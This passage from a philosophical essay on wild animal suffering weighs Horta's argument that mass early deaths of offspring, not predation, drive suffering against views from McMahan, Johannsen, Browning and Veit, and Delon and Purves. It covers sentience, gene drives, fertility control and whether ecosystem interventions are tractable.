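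Horta also objects to the assumption that suffering and enjoyment are equally easy to produce. He told the Sentience Institute that in our own lives we suffer very easily and find pleasure much harder to get. This may be true, but the reason could be that many things can go wrong, and it doesn't tell us how much energy either feeling takes. Ng thought suffering was unlikely to take much less energy than enjoyment and might even take more. If Horta is right, suffering is more likely to prevail under the model, but we would still need to know the function to tell whether it does.

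### Pleasure in a short life

Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, argue that writers on this subject list the pains of wild animals in detail and neglect their pleasures. Hungry animals enjoy eating, and cold animals enjoy getting warm. Animals also play and explore, and some evidence suggests that birds enjoy singing for its own sake. Simply being alive may feel mildly good, since this would give an animal a reason to stay alive.

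Browning and Veit also doubt that prey live in constant fear. Chronic stress damages an animal's health, so prey that avoid dangerous places may be cautious rather than afraid. As for death itself, they cite an experiment in which rats exposed to cats became less sensitive to pain, and a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids reversed the effect. They don't claim to have shown that wild lives are good on balance, and they want researchers to measure welfare in the wild instead of relying on intuition.

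Their case is strongest for adults. For the young, it depends on the immediate cause of death, since a larva that starves before catching anything has gone hungry without ever eating. Horta's bleak picture of larvae's lives is plausible if most die as they did in the tuna simulation, but much less so if predators kill most of them after a few days of successful feeding.

### When sentience begins

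Browning and Veit cite estimates that sentience begins anywhere from before hatching to several months after birth, depending on the species. Horta allows that larvae might have only faint experiences, and Browning and Veit suggest this could be because a brain that uses a lot of energy would do little to help a larva survive if survival at that age is mostly luck. Horta thinks that many animals are sentient as soon as they hatch or are born, but he agrees that wellbeing might prevail in a species if almost all its young died before they could feel anything.

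When a species has many offspring, many sentient young will die early unless almost all the offspring die before becoming sentient. If a pair has 1,000 offspring and 990 die before becoming sentient, ten become sentient and eight of those die young, as in a species with ten offspring. But if a cod lays 2 million eggs, 2,000 sentient young remain even if 99.9 percent die before becoming sentient, and 1,998 of them die early.

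A few days' difference in when sardines become sentient could matter a great deal. If they become sentient at three days, about a third of the larvae that died in the tanks studied in *Born small, die young* never felt anything, and if at ten days, 98 percent never did. In the sea, predators would presumably kill more of the older larvae.

Some young animals face a second dangerous period when they are clearly sentient. In the Sentience Institute interview, Horta gives the example of a chick that may fall when leaving the nest, injure itself and starve on the ground.

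Ng applied a stricter test, arguing that consciousness could evolve only in species with flexible behaviour, because it would use resources without benefiting an animal with fixed responses. He considered it debatable whether invertebrates and the lower vertebrates pass this test, yet his table of large broods includes oysters, scallops and houseflies. If they fail, the argument does not apply to many of the most prolific animals.

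### Most animals and total suffering

In the same interview, Horta distinguished two claims that people often confuse. He thinks it very likely that most individual wild animals have net-negative lives. He also believes that total suffering exceeds total wellbeing, but is less sure of this because animals with good lives tend to live much longer than those with bad ones. The first claim could be true even if the second were false. For example, if 998 young have lives worth −1 each and two survivors have lives worth +600 each, almost every life is bad but the total is +202.

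Browning and Veit make the same distinction and apply it to Horta's original cod figures, on which one brood suffers for about 2.3 days in all. They rate this suffering at the maximum intensity, 100 out of 100, and assume that the two survivors each live for 16 years, with barely good lives rated 0.1 out of 100. They say pleasure then outweighs suffering by more than eight times, but their figures give about five times, since 2 × 5,840 days × 0.1 is 1,168 and 2.3 days × 100 is about 230.

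The more serious problem is that Browning and Veit count only one brood. Horta's cod spawn every year, and in a stable population only two offspring survive from all of a pair's broods together. After six broods, suffering exceeds happiness. With Horta's later assumptions, including ten minutes of suffering for each larva, it does so by more than 500 to 1 after a single brood. Browning and Veit are right that we can't infer total suffering from the number of deaths, but their example depends on guesses as much as his does.

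Horta's belief about most individuals is the better supported of the two because it doesn't require comparing a larva's death with years of adult life. But it assumes both that most animals that die young, or at least most of those we should count, are sentient and that their short lives are mostly bad. The second assumption is reasonable for animals that starve soon after hatching but uncertain for the rest.

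Horta told the Sentience Institute that he hopes he is wrong about how common suffering is, and that as an egalitarian he would still be very concerned if only a minority of wild animals had very bad lives. His concern for the worst off therefore doesn't depend on whether reproduction or predation is the deeper cause, or on whether suffering prevails. It does depend on some of the animals with terrible lives being sentient, which is much easier to believe of a starving fledgling than of a three-day-old sardine.

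## Which ways of helping wild animals each view favours

If the number of offspring is the cause of early death, removing predators does not solve the main problem. To reduce early deaths, either animals must have fewer young, or the species that have very many must become less numerous. Those species could decline if slow-breeding animals ate more of the available food. Counting deaths leaves out how the young die, which is what McMahan cares about when he writes about predation.

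### Johannsen's two problems

In *Animal Rights and the Problem of r-Strategists* (2017), the philosopher Kyle Johannsen separates the problem of predation from the problem of r-strategists, animals that have many young and do not care for them. He thinks defenders of animal rights may be able to answer the first problem. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue in *Zoopolis* (2011) that preventing predation would mean separating animals from one another and controlling their breeding, and that wild animals cannot flourish without facing some risks. Johannsen accepts that this may be true of animals such as deer, because a good share of their young grow up and live well. But he finds it hard to say that a frog species is flourishing when more than 90 percent of its young die early.

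Horta's main example is a population of common wall lizards in a French cemetery. Of 570 eggs, 194 produced lizards that lived to the age of one, and 48 of these reached two, the age at which they mature. A healthy wall lizard can live for ten years, so these deaths are premature. But they are weak evidence that the lizards had bad lives, because an animal that has lived for a year has had plenty of time to feed and bask. Cod larvae support his argument better, if they are sentient.

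Johannsen proposes research on combining CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, with a gene drive. Normally an animal passes a given copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. In a gene drive, the edited gene cuts the matching part of the partner chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the edited gene into it. Nearly all the offspring then inherit the gene, so it can spread even if it makes animals reproduce less. Researchers had already done this with mosquitoes in the laboratory, in the hope of controlling malaria. Johannsen wants them to study using gene drives to make clutches and litters smaller, but would use these in the wild only if that were ecologically safe.

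He sees that smaller broods could drive a species to extinction if predators went on eating as many of the young, and that the predators might then starve. He therefore suggests also engineering plants that carnivores can live on and, if necessary, altering the carnivores to eat them. This brings him close to McMahan's idea of turning predators into plant-eaters, although he started from the problem of early death rather than predation. It also makes his proposal far more ambitious, since it now involves redesigning the prey, the plants and perhaps the predators.

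The research would harm laboratory animals. Johannsen defends it by imagining a nation in which 400 million of every 500 million infants die painfully and education could not change how people reproduce. He thinks it would be right to force some citizens to undergo genetic experiments if this prevented most of the deaths. Many people would disagree, and even those who agree are assuming that the experiments would succeed, which is the main uncertainty with ecosystems.

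By 2021 Johannsen thought it best not to campaign for gene editing yet. In *Humanitarian Assistance for Wild Animals* (2021), he recommends first building public support for modest measures such as vaccination. He also suggests a "genetic painkiller", an edit that would make pain bother young animals less while they are most likely to die. Scientists have already produced mice with a dulled capacity for pain. The edit would not change the number of early deaths, but it would make them less bad whether the animal starved or a predator ate it, so Horta and McMahan would both have reason to welcome it. Johannsen expects little effect on population sizes. That may be optimistic, because the edit would have to remove much of the suffering while leaving young animals just as careful to avoid injury.

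### What Horta would do first

In his 2010 paper, Horta wrote that people could already feed wild animals in severe winters and treat curable diseases. He thought these measures would help only a small number of animals and would not address the main problem. He prioritised starting a debate about helping wild animals, opposing speciesism, and researching how to intervene.

Ten years later, in his interview with the Sentience Institute, he recommended more specific projects: vaccinating wild animals, helping them in extreme weather, and helping those that live in cities and on farmland. He chose these mainly because they could persuade people that helping wild animals is possible and encourage scientists to do more research, and much less for the number of animals they would help. Animal Ethics, a nonprofit he co-founded, takes the same position in its video course. It expects the number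 of animals helped to matter most in the long term, but considers interest among scholars more important for now. It interviewed scientists and then surveyed several hundred scientists and students to find out what would interest them.

Vaccination has the longest record. Campaigns against rabies began in the 1970s and, according to Horta, have eradicated the disease from large parts of North America and Europe. They were meant to protect people and domestic animals, but they also spared many wild animals a terrible death. Horta would now like to see vaccination against brucellosis, which bison and other wild animals can pass to livestock. Around Yellowstone, people kill wild animals to prevent this, so a successful vaccine would also remove a reason for killing them.

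The case for starting in cities is that people have already transformed them, and researchers can monitor a small project there more easily than in a wilderness. They could then apply the lessons elsewhere.

Horta values contraception chiefly because it makes other kinds of help safer. Curing a disease or relieving a famine may let the population grow until the animals go hungry, and contraception can prevent this. At the time of the interview, Wild Animal Initiative was looking into contraceptives for city pigeons as an alternative to killing them, and Animal Ethics was studying contraception for large herbivores such as elk and deer.

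These projects don't fit well with Horta's main argument. Bison, deer and pigeons have few young compared with fish or frogs, and he complains that people picture large mammals when they think about nature. He is relying on concern for a sick bison eventually extending to a starving tadpole. It might, but a survey of which projects scientists would support cannot measure whether their sympathy will spread to other animals.

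### Fewer animals without killing them

For the long term, Horta wants scientists to compare how much suffering different ecosystems contain, so that people can favour those with less. His example is elephants, which have few young, most of which survive. He thinks they have good lives on average. They also eat huge amounts of plants that would otherwise feed much smaller animals, which would in turn feed others. An ecosystem with elephants may therefore contain fewer animals that are born only to die within days. Protecting elephants would need no new technology, since conservationists already do it for other reasons.

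Horta told the Sentience Institute that this needs more investigation because some unknown factor could change the result. Animal Ethics is more confident, saying that protecting large herbivores like elephants tends to improve the overall wellbeing of animals in an ecosystem. But the ecological studies it cites are about conservation, vegetation and biodiversity, and do not establish how the smaller animals fare. If most of those animals had good lives, by the same reasoning more elephants would mean fewer good lives. The case for protecting elephants, unlike the case for vaccinating a bison, therefore depends on the disputed balance of suffering and happiness.

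Brian Tomasik has argued that destroying habitats is good for wild animals overall because fewer of them will then exist to suffer. The interviewer contrasted this with the view of Tyler John and Jeff Sebo, who think promoting habitat destruction would be bad in practice, partly because it could make people care less about animals. Horta answered that advocating fewer animals is "something totally different" from advocating killing. For example, when elephants eat the plants before small animals can, many small animals never come into existence. Horta also worried that calls for habitat destruction would give the cause of helping wild animals a bad name.

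Horta uses his example of the pair with 800,000 sentient young to answer the possible objection that a population cannot shrink unless more animals die. In that example, one extra death is enough to halve the population, and it prevents far more deaths in the next generation.

But this benefit continues only if the population stays small. If there is still enough food for the old number of adults, four of each pair's young might survive instead of two, and the population would return to its old size in one generation. Elephants could prevent this by continuing to eat the plants. Fertility control would also do better than Horta's example in the first generation. If each pair had 400,000 young and their chances of survival stayed the same, one would survive and 399,999 would die. The population would halve, with about 400,000 fewer deaths per pair from the start.

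### What to do about predators

Horta and McMahan both favour fertility control. McMahan wants it to keep herbivores from starving after their predators have gone, while Horta wants it to keep populations from growing after people have fed or cured the animals.

Both also oppose bringing back wolves. McMahan made his case about the moose of Isle Royale. Horta made his in *The Ethics of the Ecology of Fear against the Nonspeciesist Paradigm* (2010), a paper about plans to reintroduce wolves so that frightened herbivores will do less damage to vegetation. He cites it as an example of how people could help animals by changing what they already do. He thinks such plans are speciesist because nobody would terrorise human beings to protect plants. This is a strong objection to using fear as a tool, but it doesn't settle what to do if the herbivores then become too numerous and starve, so Horta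 needs fertility control here as much as McMahan does.

McMahan and Horta differ more about predators that are already there. For McMahan, the suffering of the prey is itself a reason to reduce predation. For Horta, the effect on the numbers of other animals also matters a great deal. Fewer wolves might mean more deer, which would eat plants that now feed small, prolific animals, but fewer insect-eating birds might mean many more insects. His view therefore supports removing some predators and keeping others, though in most cases nobody knows enough to say which.

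Pablo Neira, a student at Oxford, argues for acting on predation in particular. In *Why Preventing Predation Can Be a Morally Right Cause for Effective Altruism?*, Neira (2023) addresses effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He imagines an antelope caught in some branches while a hyena eats it alive for hours. A passer-by called Anna could safely free the antelope and leave the hyena a plant-based substitute identical to antelope meat. Neira argues that we would think Anna had to help a human victim, so unless we are speciesists, we should think much the same about the antelope.

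Neira is right about Anna, but his example leaves out what makes predation difficult. He gives the hyena a perfect meal but doesn't say whether the antelope's descendants will have enough grass. He also argues that predation is an important problem because there are so many wild animals, although many of them suffer from hunger, disease or bad weather instead. Their numbers are a reason to help wild animals in general, but not to start with predators.

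Neira proposes four courses of action. Two are McMahan's methods, making predators herbivorous or letting them die out through contraception, and he wants more research and pilot programmes before anyone tries them on a large scale. He thinks people could immediately begin the other two, which are to stop spending money on conserving predators and to replant forests with vegetation that is less likely to support them. But the counterproductivity objection applies equally whether predators disappear from neglect or people remove them. Replanting forests is similar to Horta's idea of favouring better ecosystems, but it aims to reduce the number of predators, and a forest with few predators could still be full of insects that lay hundreds of eggs.

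In reply to a reader, Neira pointed out that people already protect newly hatched sea turtles from predators until they reach the sea. McMahan's argument supports this practice because it saves hatchlings from being eaten on the beach. Horta's argument gives a reason to hesitate, because if more turtles survive to lay eggs, more hatchlings may die young in later generations.

### Whether large interventions can work

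In *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable*, Delon and Purves (2018) accept that we have reason to prevent suffering in nature, but deny that we can predict whether a large intervention would reduce it or make it worse. They discuss Johannsen's gene drives and a plan by the philosopher David Pearce, similar to McMahan's, to turn predators into plant-eaters.

Delon and Purves argue mostly on ecological grounds. An ecosystem can absorb some disturbance, but too much may abruptly change it into a different state. This is less likely if several species play the same role, because one can replace another, and they think both proposals would reduce this overlap. Prolific species also tend to recover well from disruption. If people made them breed slowly without making each animal hardier, disease or a change in habitat might wipe them out. Former predators could compete with their former prey for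 plants. A second gene drive might reverse the genetic change, but it could not undo the damage to the ecosystem. Climate change makes all of this harder to predict.

They add that many people think causing harm is worse than allowing it. An intervention would cause some animals to suffer who would otherwise have been spared, so on this view it would have to prevent much more harm than it caused.

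This is a good case against releasing gene drives now, and Johannsen agrees that they are not ready. It is a less convincing case for keeping ecosystems as they are. Delon and Purves value resilience partly because resilient ecosystems are more predictable, but if Horta is right, those ecosystems predictably produce an enormous number of painful early deaths.

Horta gave a version of this reply to the Sentience Institute, saying that critics exaggerate the uncertainty and underestimate how bad things already are. If animals lay 10,000 eggs and two of the young survive, even a disaster that halved the number of survivors would only raise early deaths from 9,998 to 9,999. Unexpected effects could also be good, and people seldom raise this objection to conservation projects. Delon and Purves concede that their argument may count against some of those projects too, though they think other values,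 such as the health of an ecosystem, could still justify them.

The example of the 10,000 eggs covers only one way an intervention could fail. An intervention could also lead to many more eggs. *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, treats this as a serious danger. According to Faunalytics' summary of the article, *Should Humans Prevent Wild Animal Suffering?*, major disturbances tend to favour animals that reproduce rapidly and die young. On Horta's account, favouring such animals is about the worst thing an intervention could do, so he has more reason than most people to be careful about disturbing ecosystems.

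Horta and Teran (2023), in *Reducing Wild Animal Suffering Effectively*, answer the charge that helping wild animals is impracticable by pointing to vaccination, rescue from harmful weather and help for animals that live alongside humans. These are practicable, but Delon and Purves had already said that they did not object to small interventions, and they recommend starting with small experiments and gradually extending them. The two sides therefore largely agree about what to do now. They disagree more about methods that could change whole ecosystems, which Horta and Teran also defend. Protecting elephants is less uncertain than releasing a gene drive, because people have done it for a long time, but its effect on total suffering is still of a kind that Delon and Purves think we cannot predict.

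Delon and Purves also suspect that more research may not help much. Faria disagrees, arguing in *Animal Ethics in the Wild* (2022) that how feasible it is to help wild animals depends partly on whether people try. Her point is fair, since nobody will learn how to help them without studying the problem, though there may be no method to find.

*Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026) treats intervention as more urgent than Horta did in 2010. It argues that research for some distant future is not enough because animals are suffering now, and that acting can be justified when the likely benefits are large and the ecological risks relatively small. According to Faunalytics, the article counts ecosystem disruption and irreversible damage against an intervention. It favours treating very painful diseases such as mange and eliminating some parasites whose ecological roles other species could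 fill. It also suggests testing riskier methods on islands and restoring land in ways that favour long-lived animals.

Some of the necessary tools already exist. Rabies vaccination has protected wild populations with fairly mild ecological disruption, and Animal Ethics credits vaccination with eliminating rinderpest, a viral disease of cattle and many of their wild relatives. People can deliver fertility control through injections, darts or edible pellets, but so far only on a small scale. The article's clearest example of how fewer births can help is the sterilisation of feral cats. In an unmanaged colony, most kittens die before they grow up. When people catch, sterilise and return the adults, fewer kittens are born and the whole group fares better. This treats the underlying cause directly, but someone has to catch the cats one at a time, which nobody could do with the cod of the Gulf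 of Maine. Genetic methods might one day reach such animals, but they need much more testing.
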